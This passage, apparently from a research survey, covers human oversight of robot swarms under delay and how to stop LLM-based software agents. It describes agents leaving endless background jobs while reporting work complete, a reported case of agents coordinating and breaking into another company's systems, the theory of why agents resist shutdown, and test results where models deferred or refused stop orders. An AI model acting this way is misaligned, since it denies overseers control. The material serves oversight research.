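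Only one robot needs to carry a report back. CSIRO Data61's robots bid for tasks, and one robot could take over another's return trip if it already held all the data and could get back sooner. Robot 7 could likewise hand its report to a robot nearer the post and keep searching.

Some later designs replace chance meetings with scheduled ones. In *iHERO* (2024), whenever two robots meet, they agree when and where to meet next, and whether one of them should visit the operator first. *FlyKites* (2025) lets the operator set the longest acceptable gap between visits. When robots meet, they compare the times of their last visits, and if the next visit would be too late, the one with the newest data goes to the operator. In *BodyGuards* (2026), the operator also moves, and the robots act as escorts. A returning robot meets the operator at a point on the operator's planned route, chosen to minimise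 the operator's estimated time to the destination.

Appointments also help oversight because a missed one is a warning. If the operator has set a limit of 30 minutes between visits and no robot has come back after 40, something is probably wrong. But a robot that arrives on time can still bring news that is older than 30 minutes. In *FlyKites*, each robot meets only its two neighbours in a ring. With 20 robots, news from the far side of the ring could need ten handovers to reach the robot that visits the operator.

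Scheduled meetings can also be badly timed. *IR2* (2024) notes that robots may then have to backtrack through places where there is little left to learn. Leaving meetings to chance avoids this, but *IR2* adds that it makes performance vary widely and doesn't guarantee that the robots will finish exploring.

### Whether to believe a late report

Robot 7's signature protects the report on its way, but it doesn't stop robot 7 from changing its own records later, or an intruder who takes it over from doing so. A hash-chained log makes such changes detectable. A hash function H computes the fingerprints, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same one. Each fingerprint in the log covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

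hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

Changing the entry for 13:40 changes its fingerprint and every later one. Strobel and colleagues' shared ledger links its blocks in a similar way, but here each robot keeps its own chain, so a partition can't stop the robot from adding entries.

Someone who controls robot 7 could still change an entry and recompute every later fingerprint in the chain, so robots should swap their latest signed fingerprints whenever they meet. This takes about 100 bytes. If robot 3 received a fingerprint from robot 7 at 13:50, robot 7 can no longer rewrite its 13:40 entry without contradicting the copy robot 3 holds. Under the random-meeting model, a robot meets one of the other 19 about every five minutes, so an entry doesn't stay unprotected for long. A robot that gives different versions of its log to different peers can be caught when those peers compare the fingerprints it signed.

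These exchanges also help show when robot 7 wrote an entry, even if its clock is wrong. Robot 3's copy shows that the entry existed by 13:50. If the entry includes the signature on a lease renewal that the post issued at 13:30, robot 7 can't have written it before then.

People can use a fingerprint to check a log but not to rebuild it. If robot 7 sinks, its photograph is lost unless another robot holds a copy. Robots should therefore carry full copies of each other's serious reports and fingerprints of the rest.

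None of this shows that an entry was true when the robot wrote it. CSIRO Data61's robots sent 174 false reports in an hour because their detectors made mistakes, and every one could have carried a valid signature. If robot 7 were hostile, it could invent the forced door. Robot 14 could also leave a real one out of its log. If the two logs disagree, the operator knows that at least one is wrong or incomplete, but not which. To find out, the operator needs independent evidence, such as a report from a third robot or a visit to the door.

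### When all the reports arrive at once

In the final, one of CERBERUS's robots sent 30 reports of carbon dioxide in five minutes. The team had set its alarm at 1,500 parts per million, half the level DARPA specified, so that robots would detect a leak from a distance. As the robot moved closer to the source, it kept sending revised locations. The reports appeared in a queue in order of arrival. The supervisor, who was also directing the other robots, scored no points between minutes 15 and 33.

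After a long partition, many more reports could arrive at once. CSIRO Data61's four ground robots each sent about 50 reports in an hour. If ten robots across the river produced reports at that rate during a three-hour partition, about 1,500 would be waiting when contact returned. At ten seconds each, the operator would need more than four hours to read them.

The radio link can become overloaded before the operator does. Saboia and colleagues found that an earlier version of their network became congested when robots rejoined it and sent their messages again. They added a limit called a token bucket, which gives each type of message a fixed allowance of tokens. Sending a message uses up tokens, so a backlog of maps can't take over the whole link.

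Stricter detectors would send people fewer reports but miss more. MARBLE's supervisor scored six objects from the robots' automatic visual reports after going through only 21 of them, 10 of which were false. But those detectors had also missed the five objects that the supervisor found in the camera images. Teams in the Challenge could submit only 45 reports for 40 objects, which *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) calls a significant incentive to avoid false ones. For oversight, the threshold for reporting should depend on the harm a missed report could do. A robot might report a slightly slow wheel only when it is sure, but report a suspected break-in on weak evidence.

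The operator's screen should list incidents by how much harm ignoring them could cause, rather than by time of arrival. CERBERUS's 30 gas reports would then have appeared as one line that updated itself. The system can delete a robot's old positions when a newer one arrives, as MARBLE's robots did, but it has to keep old warnings. If robot 14 forced a door at 13:40 and stopped at 14:25, the operator should see both facts together, so that nobody sends a boat to stop a robot that has already stopped.

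A hostile robot could also send hundreds of false alarms to bury a true one. Limiting each robot's share of the screen prevents this if robots sign their reports and one robot can't pose as several. The screen should still show how many of each robot's reports it is hiding and let the operator open them, because a robot that sends 300 alarms may have found 300 problems.

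## How well can people direct a group through delay?

Once reports reach the operator, the next task is to redirect the robots. Suppose the operator learns that people may be trapped around Station Road and wants more robots there. If only three of the 20 are within range, the others will receive any order late or not at all.

### Ways to influence a group

An operator can command every robot at once, steer a few that the others follow, place markers that change how nearby robots behave, or tell the group to switch to a pre-planned behaviour.

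| Method | What the operator sends | If only three of the 20 robots are in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | One command for all, such as "head north" | Those three leave and the group splits |
| Leaders | Steering commands for one or two robots | Robots near a leader follow it, and the rest carry on |
| Beacons | An instruction for any robot near a certain place | Robots obey when they pass the beacon, even if they never pass the post |
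| Behaviour selection | The name of a behaviour, such as "spread out" | Some robots follow the new plan and others the old one |

Other robots can pass a broadcast on to those out of range, but a direction soon goes out of date. A robot that receives "head north" an hour late will start from a different street than if the order had arrived on time. An order that names a place and a time, such as "be in Station Road by three", is less affected by the delay.

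An operator needs a link only to the leader robots, because neighbouring robots respond to what they sense around them. Kolling and colleagues report that operators generally had better control when robots could recognise a leader and copy its heading. When sensors were very inaccurate, control was better if the others couldn't tell leaders apart and the leaders gradually shifted the group's average heading. Driving a leader by remote control requires a fast link, but occasional instructions can be enough. In one ocean trial, operators corrected robots' courses only when the robots surfaced.

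A physical beacon, such as a small transmitter at a junction, needs no link to the post once it is in place. A virtual beacon, which is a mark on the robots' map, has to be sent to the robots like any other message. Either kind may keep attracting robots after the operator has changed their mind, so it should have an expiry time.

An operator can select a behaviour with a short message and leave the details to the robots, but choosing the right behaviour at the right moment is difficult. Kolling and colleagues report that untrained operators did better in a foraging task by selecting behaviours than by placing beacons. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, add that beacons became more useful as the swarm grew, because they needed less intervention. In simple surroundings, swarms did best with no operator. These comparisons concern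 the group's size and surroundings, so they don't show which method is best when most of the group is out of reach.

### What ten seconds of delay did

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) reports the first experiment on how delay affects a person controlling a swarm. Twenty-one participants steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so participants had to keep the robots together.

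They had three commands. One stopped the robots, one gave them a heading, and one made them move apart if they were too close and together if they were too far apart. Each robot misjudged the heading by a random amount, then averaged its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds until connected robots agreed on a direction.

Each participant worked under three conditions, in random order. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture took 10 seconds to come back, so participants saw the effect of a command 20 seconds after sending it. The third had the same delay, but the screen also showed a shadow ahead of each robot, marking its predicted position based on its speed and heading.

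| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Target-rich area covered per second | 1.47 m² | 0.98 m² | 1.24 m² |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Algebraic connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Delay cut the number of targets found by 16%, and the predictive display recovered about two-thirds of that loss. Because the remaining gap was not statistically significant, Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the problem. But with only 21 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small gap. They also report no direct test of whether, under delay, participants with the display did better than those without it.

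### When waiting helps

Participants gave about a third fewer commands when there was a delay, and their swarms stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues see this as evidence of "neglect benevolence", the idea that leaving a swarm alone for a while after a command can help it. Each new heading introduces errors that the robots need several rounds of averaging to remove. If the operator keeps correcting the robots, they never settle, and the group may break up.

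Participants with no delay gave the most commands and found the most targets, so the experiment doesn't show that waiting improves the search. Better connections didn't make up for late information. Kolling and colleagues later wrote that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse, but the original results show this only for connectivity, not for targets found. Roundtree and colleagues describe a separate study in which too much steering did reduce performance, because it kept the robots' automatic search from working.

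Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, gave the idea a formal definition. Suppose the robots are moving into one formation when the operator decides on another. If the operator waits for a time t before sending the new order, the total time to reach the second formation is

T(t) = t + R(t),

where R(t) is how long the robots need from wherever they have got to by then. Waiting helps if T(t) is less than T(0) for some t above zero. Nagavalli and colleagues proved that this happens in a class of linear systems and devised an algorithm to find the best moment.

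Waiting can save time, even with a single robot. Suppose a robot slows down as it nears its goal, so that its speed in metres per minute always equals its remaining distance in metres. It has just set off towards a point 100 metres away when the operator decides to send it to a point 10 metres away instead. If the new order arrives at once, the robot keeps slowing as it approaches and takes 4.6 minutes to get within 10 centimetres of the nearer point. If the order arrives after 6.3 seconds, the robot is just passing that point and can stop there.

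Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people can learn to choose roughly the right moment, and that displays showing how close the robots are to agreement can help. But an operator can't use this skill if delivery times are unpredictable. If the order in the example arrived after 30 seconds, the robot would take just over six minutes in total, longer than if the operator hadn't waited. It would be better to let the robot do the timing, with an order such as "stop when you reach the ten-metre mark".

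### Why an emergency stop should not wait

The stop command in Walker and colleagues' experiment made the robots stop their motors. A robot can do this without agreeing on anything with its neighbours, so there is no benefit in the operator waiting. The robots moved at half a metre a second, so each would travel five metres while the order was in transit, and another ten if the operator waited 20 seconds before sending it. Walker and colleagues report no results for the stop command, and Nagavalli and colleagues studied changes of formation, so neither study gives a reason to delay an emergency stop.

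A stop command can still be badly timed if the robots are sharing a load or flying above one another. The operator should send it immediately anyway and let the robots control how they stop safely, because they have current data on what they are carrying, while the operator's information may be out of date.

Patience matters more after an operator orders a stop. If the delayed screen still shows the robots moving, the operator may think the order has failed. Repeating the order does no harm, but sending the robots somewhere else could set them moving again.

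### How many robots one person can handle

Researchers call the number of robots one person can control at once "fan-out". In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed the equation

FO = AT / IT.

Activity time (AT) is how long a robot makes useful progress after an order. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator spends on that robot for each order. If a robot can search for four minutes on each order, and each order takes 30 seconds of the operator's attention, one person can keep eight robots busy. A driver can handle only one car because a moving car needs almost constant steering.

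Interaction time includes noticing which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, deciding what to do and giving the command. Olsen and Wood expected this time to rise as robots were added, because the operator has more robots to check and more situations to remember.

*Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reports that performance in early studies levelled off at about eight robots. But users in those studies gave each robot its own goal, so the limit doesn't apply to single commands for a whole group.

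Shahrokhi and colleagues tested such commands in online games. Players used a single shared control to make between 1 and 500 simulated particles push a block through a maze. They were fastest with about 130 particles and slowed only gradually as the number rose to 500. In another game, where players had to move the particles into set positions, larger groups took longer. The limit therefore depends on both the task and the type of command.

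In a third game, players who saw only the average position of 100 particles finished faster than those who saw every particle. Showing the average also saves bandwidth, but it is a poor way to check that every robot has stopped. If 19 robots have stopped and one is still driving at half a metre a second, the average position moves at only 2.5 centimetres a second, so the group looks almost stationary.

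Roundtree and colleagues studied one operator helping four groups of 200 simulated aircraft choose new sites. They compared a display of every aircraft with a simplified display of each group, using two decision-making algorithms. No combination of display and algorithm was best on every measure.

In the flooded town, contact with the robots limits the operator more than attention does. If each robot received four minutes of work whenever it passed the post, about once every 100 minutes, it would be idle 96% of the time. The operator would be busy for only about 30 seconds in every five minutes. Orders therefore have to contain hours of work, so the limits on delegated authority matter more.

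### One commander and over 100 vehicles

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested group-level commands outdoors by sending swarms into mock towns at US Army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two commanders from one team at the final exercise in November 2021. They usually worked one at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. A commander could launch a prepared plan or order a task, such as surveying a building. A central dispatcher could then choose suitable vehicles, so the swarm was not a peer-to-peer collective. In one shift, a single commander deployed 103 different ground and air vehicles, some simulated.

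To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these measurements into scores for mental, physical, listening and speaking effort. The researchers combined the scores into an overall figure every five seconds and treated 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) reached that threshold.

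The commander was rarely overloaded overall, although Adams and colleagues write in their abstract that the workload crossed the threshold "frequently". The overload came in bursts. On a day when important visitors were watching, 16% of the workload estimates from the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken spell lasted just over four minutes and came the next day, while the team was struggling with network failures.

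The true figure could be higher or lower. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual effort from an average in a model of another task. The noise meter also failed for much of the exercise, and stress appeared to inflate the estimates of physical effort. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had years of practice. Other team members watched for danger, changed batteries and passed on instructions. The exercise shows that an expert with a support team can direct a large fleet, but it doesn't show whether a newcomer could do it alone.

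The commanders said choosing vehicles one by one was especially demanding. One commander felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the automatic selection to keep real and simulated vehicles apart, because a mistake could have endangered the safety crew. Choosing vehicles individually brings back the limit that group commands are meant to avoid.

Vehicles lost contact whenever something blocked their line of sight to the base station. At times the network lagged so much that the positions on the commander's screen were at least 30 seconds old. "We were flying blind," one commander said, but the team kept issuing orders.

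On 17 November, a commander launched a plan at 13:31 in strong wind, but the screen didn't show where the vehicles were. Some of the drones soon began falling. Colleagues urged a recall, but the commander couldn't issue orders until the position data returned, and began trying to recall the drones at 13:37. Designers should make sure that operators can send a stop or recall order without live position data, since the data may fail when the order is most urgent.

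The next day, two commanders sharing a shift lost contact with their vehicles at about 14:35. At 14:40, the estimated workload of the commander wearing sensors was 34, the lowest of the ten readings Adams and colleagues list for the shift. A low workload can therefore mean that the operator can no longer do anything.

### What operators know about their robots

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Researchers can measure it by pausing a task, hiding the screen and asking questions. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) did this with six experienced drone pilots. Each supervised simulated building inspections through a headset that showed a miniature model of the site.

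| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status, out of 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress, out of 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Fifteen drones covered about 480 points in total, compared with about 200 for five. A manager who looked only at output would keep adding drones, even though the pilots knew less about the state of each one. With 15 drones, pilots tended to leave them alone and respond to alerts, which works only if the alerts arrive. Six pilots are too few to establish a firm limit, but most of them considered five drones realistic for actual flights.

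Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 31 people to guide 20 simulated robots to a target while avoiding hazards. On their second attempts, participants who answered more awareness questions correctly tended to get the robots closer to the target (correlation 0.61). Perceiving the situation and predicting the next few seconds mattered more than understanding it. Awareness may not have caused the better performance, since a search that is going well may be easier to follow.

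Participants' ratings of their own awareness did not correlate significantly with performance. This is a reason for caution about *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), which relied on such ratings. Its 18 participants reported better awareness without extra workload when the interface used touch cues, either alone or with a visual display. Touch cues may well help an operator notice an alert, but a test of what participants knew would be stronger evidence.

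The number of robots on the screen can also change suddenly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and asked them the colour of one that vanished. Workload generally felt the same or lower after a small increase in drones, and the same or higher after a small decrease. These effects disappeared when the number changed by eight, but participants became less accurate after an increase of that size.

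Ten robots on the far bank of the river could regain contact and reappear on the operator's screen at once. The results suggest drawing attention to them a few at a time, while still listing all ten so that the operator doesn't overlook one. But spotting a missing dot is much simpler than supervising a search, and Hunt and colleagues call for studies of more complex missions.

### From seconds to hours

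In Walker and colleagues' experiment, every command arrived exactly ten seconds after it was sent. Some of the lessons probably apply to longer delays, including that old information makes steering harder and that operators benefit from seeing where the robots should be by now.

A position predicted from a robot's last known speed and heading would be almost meaningless after half an hour without contact. At half a metre a second, the robot could be up to 900 metres from its last known position by then, compared with at most 10 metres after 20 seconds. The screen could instead show the streets assigned to the robot, the age of its last report and the time its lease expires. A robot that is working properly will stop when its lease expires, so the operator can be surer of its stopping time than of its position.

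Longer delays also leave more orders in circulation. In the flooded town, an order takes about 34 minutes on average to reach all 20 robots. An operator who issued a new one every ten minutes would often have several spreading at once, with different robots obeying different orders. With sequence numbers, every robot would eventually follow the newest order, but only if the operator stopped issuing new orders for long enough. Except in an emergency, the operator should wait for receipts before changing the plan again.

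Plans that need frequent human help also work poorly with long delays. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes an interface that combines a language model with temporal logic, a formal way of stating what must happen and in what order. In a study with 18 volunteers, operators were under less pressure when the robots could complete a plan without help than when the plan failed and the language model had to be consulted again. If each failed plan took hours to report and correct, the robots would need alternatives to try before asking for help.

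None of these experiments shows how well people remember orders they sent hours ago, or how well they hand those orders over to a colleague at the end of a shift. The Subterranean Challenge comes closer, since robots explored out of contact for minutes at a time, but each scored run lasted only an hour. A better test would have an operator supervise a simulated search for a whole shift, with unpredictable gaps in contact of an hour or more. Researchers could pause the simulation to ask the operator which orders each robot had received, then hand the search to a second operator and ask the same question.

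## What does stopping mean for software agents built on language models?

Software agents usually run on online computers, so a stop order can reach them in under a second. A search robot in a cellar is harder to reach, but its operator knows that it exists and roughly where it went. The operator of software agents may not know which computers they are on, how many there are, or which other agents they have started. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated with one another although they were meant to be isolated, and OpenAI took about a week to learn that some had broken into another company's systems, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

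A software agent built on a language model consists of the model and a program around it, often called a harness. The model only produces text. The harness gives it the task, carries out the commands it writes, such as to edit a file or make a payment, and returns the results so that the model can choose the next step. An operator who controls the harness can stop the agent without its agreement by not calling the model again. But work the agent has already started may continue.

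### Following a stop through delegated tasks

Suppose the operator in the flooded town also uses a software agent to find beds for people who are leaving. At one o'clock the agent starts two sub-agents, one for hotels and one for buses. The hotel agent asks a booking company for 50 rooms, and the request waits in the company's queue. The bus agent obtains its own credential for the relief fund's bank account and schedules a six o'clock job to pay for ten buses. At two o'clock the operator learns that a school has opened as a shelter and shuts down the first agent.

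| What is left | Why the shutdown misses it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The two sub-agents | They run as separate programs | Passing the stop down to them |
| The bus agent's credential | The bank issued it separately | Revoking it, or letting it expire |
| The payment at six | A scheduler will start it, even if no agent is running | Deleting the job, or having the bank check at six whether the authority still stands |
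| The request for 50 rooms | The booking company has already accepted it | Action by the booking company |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes sub-agents that keep running unseen to gaps in how an organisation tracks its agents, and recommends that parent agents pass the stop signal to their sub-agents. This would halt the two sub-agents but not the payment, because no program is running between two and six o'clock to receive the signal.

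Agents can create such leftovers without being asked. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agents responded to routine requests by setting up background programs and scheduled jobs with no end condition. One agent, Ash, handled a task by starting two scripts that would run forever, then declared the setup complete. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash answered that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to stop later, but it left the existing ones running.

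Ordinary stop controls don't solve this. MCP and A2A, two standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another, let a program ask to cancel a task. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that an acknowledgement shows only that the other side accepted or attempted the cancellation. It also cites *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), which tested the stop controls in toolkits for building agents and found that some tasks kept running after a cancellation or time-out and some work ran twice.

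The harness can prevent some of this by keeping its own record of each agent's parent. In *L3M* (2026), an agent must request a sub-agent from the harness, which records the child under its parent's name. The child's permissions must lie within the parent's, and retiring an agent also retires all its descendants. The harness lends each child part of its parent's budget, but never more than the parent has left. A parent therefore can't give its full budget to each of several children, as the team leader could with permission to force doors. However, the record covers only agents that the harness started, so it would not include the booking company's own agents.

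Stopping a whole branch can also stop too much. If a neighbouring town uses the same bus agent, for example, it would lose that agent too. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes that an operator withdraw one named delegation, rather than an agent or a branch. The bus agent would then stay active while anyone else still authorises it. If both towns withdraw at once, the system has to consider the two withdrawals together. Otherwise neither would stop the bus agent, because the other town's authority would still seem to stand.

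### Showing that nothing more can happen

An agent that works for two towns might still pay for one town's buses after that town has withdrawn its authority, if the agent stays active for the other. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for showing that a withdrawn authority can't cause anything new, even if the agents that held it are still working for someone else.

First, the system records that the operator's authority has ended, after which nobody can issue new permissions under it. Next, each outside service sets up what Zhu and Wang call a fence, a check at the point where an action takes effect. The bank's fence would reject the six o'clock payment even though the operator approved it at one. Each service then reports what it accepted before its fence went up and which messages it exchanged with other services. Work for the neighbouring town may continue only if the system explicitly moves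 it to that town's authority.

Finally, the system compares the messages sent with the messages received, because reports can be true when made and still leave out a message in transit. The booking company might report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends an order to a hotel, and the hotel might report that nothing has arrived just before the order does.

The result is "quiescent" if everything matches, "not quiescent" if something is known to be live, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A missing answer never counts as a success, however long the wait, just as a missing receipt from a robot doesn't show that it has stopped.

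In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action still took effect in all three runs that relied on cancellation alone or on ending the authority without fences. Services rejected it in all four runs with fences, including one with a restart. These were small tests of their own software and involved no real outside services. The procedure depends on services cooperating. If a booking company offers no way to query, block or confirm a request, and the request never expires, the answer stays indeterminate. The procedure also doesn't undo completed actions, so rooms booked before the fence was in place stay booked.

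### Where a stop can act

Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where someone could have stopped an agent but didn't, they mostly lacked technical capacity rather than legal authority. But an agent depends on several organisations, each of which can cut off something different.

| Where the stop acts | What it ends | What it can miss |
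|---|---|---|
| Harness | One agent's next step | Copies, and jobs on other machines |
| Model provider | Every agent that uses the blocked account or model | Agents that switch models, and scripts that need no model |
| Credentials | New actions at services that check them | Credentials issued separately, and work already accepted |
| Hosting | Everything on the rented machines | Copies with another host or on private machines |
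| Payments | New purchases, including more hosting | Anything already paid for |
| Chips | All computing on a chip whose licence has run out | Chips without the mechanism |

Stopping the harness is the most precise option, but the operator has to know where it is running. The model provider doesn't need to know this, because the agent sends it a request at each step. But withdrawing a model cuts off every agent that relies on it, whatever the agent is doing. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and one of them, Claude Fable 5, returned worldwide only on 1 July. A provider also can't cut off a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

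Cloud companies can suspend a customer's account, a measure that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as usable now. But the customer can move to a host in a less regulated country, and suspension doesn't affect machines the customer owns.

Blocking payments stops an agent more slowly, since it can use up whatever it has already bought. A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay without human approval, but administrators can still shut down its servers. Some developers say a wallet makes an agent able to survive on its own, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls a misconception. Some blockchain payment systems make it harder for anyone to block a transaction, so blocking payments is a less reliable way to stop agents that use them.

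An operator who suspects that agents are running in unknown places should use several of these methods, starting by blocking the creation of new agents and credentials. Otherwise an agent could start replacements while the operator was shutting down the existing ones.

### A lease built into a chip

Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown locations, shielded and disconnected from the Internet. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes AI chips that stop unless someone keeps authorising them.

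Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of countries. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each authorised operation. When it reaches zero, the block disables a part of the chip that computation depends on.

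Unlike an old order to resume, an old licence can't be reused, because the block now requires a licence with a different random number.

Petrie's allowance counts operations, whereas a robot's lease counts time. If a chip has U operations left and performs s per second, it will stop after

U / s

seconds. The chip needs no clock for an attacker to slow down, but the authoriser also gets no fixed deadline. An allowance that lasts a day at full speed lasts two days at half speed, and a chip that stays powered on but idle can keep its allowance for later.

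Licences involve the same trade-off over length as a robot's lease. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate users, and carrying them on storage devices if necessary. An agent on a licensed chip could then run for days after the authoriser decided to stop it.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion transistors. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Stealing the authoriser's private key would be easier, since the thief could then issue unlimited licences. Destroying every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to approve the key's use.

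This design has not yet been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical, and notes Petrie's warning that new chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace older ones. Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, while a single agent may need only a few. A lapsed licence would also stop everything else on the chip, but the authoriser wouldn't have to know how many agents were running there.

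### Agents that no single party can halt

Some developers leave out the off-switch on purpose. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people, mostly developers or founders, with experience of such agents. The agents hold the keys to their own cryptocurrency wallets and may run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. The design appeals because people can entrust money to an agent without worrying that its developer will seize the funds. An off-switch would give the developer back some of the control the design is meant to remove.

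Hu and colleagues write that these agents have no kill switch by default and could run forever as long as they can pay for computing. Hosting rented by the hour ends when payment stops, but an agent with its own income can keep paying without asking anyone.

The interviews also show that few of these agents are that independent. One developer said that most "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access", meaning access to outside software services such as a hosted language model. Another interviewee pointed out that the models and much of the logic run on centralised platforms. The owner of a sealed processor can also still unplug it, and the agent then needs another host willing to run it.

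This dependence could shrink as more capable models become available to download. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that pay for and extend their own operation as a near-term possibility.

Some developers have added partial remedies. On Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue their own tokens and breed new agents, the server stops an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. This removes unpopular agents, but a harmful one could continue as long as investors liked it. Another interviewee suggested letting a group of key holders freeze an agent together, so that it could still be stopped without any one person controlling it. One developer said that even then it is very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't start up again elsewhere.

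### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Most of these methods work whether or not the agent agrees to stop. Agreement matters when nobody controls everything the agent depends on, or when the agent can interfere with the stop. A goal can give it a reason to interfere, because a stopped agent usually can't achieve anything more.

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows when an agent loses its reason to allow shutdown. The agent can take an action at once, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the agent thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person knows which case is true and will block a harmful action, waiting is worth 6, so the agent should leave the switch alone. An agent that is certain the action is worth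 10 gains nothing by waiting. If it also thinks the person would wrongly block the action 10% of the time, waiting is worth 9 instead of 10, and the agent has a reason to disable the switch.

Thornley's 2024 theorems concern agents with fixed and consistent preferences. They show that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this means giving up something they value, and that more patient agents will give up more. For example, an agent that values finishing its task at 10 and being stopped early at 4 would give up to 6 to keep running. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, but to prefer better results among runs of the same length.

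Language models may not have preferences as consistent as these arguments require, so researchers also test how the models behave. In earlier experiments, some models resisted shutdown to finish a task.

### Testing whether agents stop when told

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary agent tasks into shutdown tests. They took a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at a random point, inserted an order to stop and asked a model to respond. The model could answer TERMINATE to stop, DEFER to postpone stopping, REJECT to refuse, or VALIDATE to have the harness check the order's digital signature before the model decided.

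The researchers tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). With six versions of the order and ten cut-off points per recording, they planned 63,000 tests. An answer counted as non-compliant if the model postponed or refused the order, or tried to continue the task. This happened in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

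Biyani and colleagues also ran the first two collections with unsigned orders that the models had no way to check. In a third test, they planted fake orders in files and query results that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to carry on. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Non-compliant with a signed order | Stopped on a signed order | Stopped on an unsigned order | Stopped on a planted fake |
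|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |

The first two columns of figures don't add up to 100% because some answers, such as empty or malformed ones, neither stopped nor continued the task. Biyani and colleagues counted these answers as non-compliance for unsigned orders but not for signed ones, which exaggerates the benefit of signatures. The share of orders that led to a stop is a fairer comparison, and by that measure six of the seven models still did better with signed orders. DeepSeek did much worse with them, and a fifth of its answers to signed orders neither stopped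 nor continued the task, so it may have struggled with the more complicated reply format.

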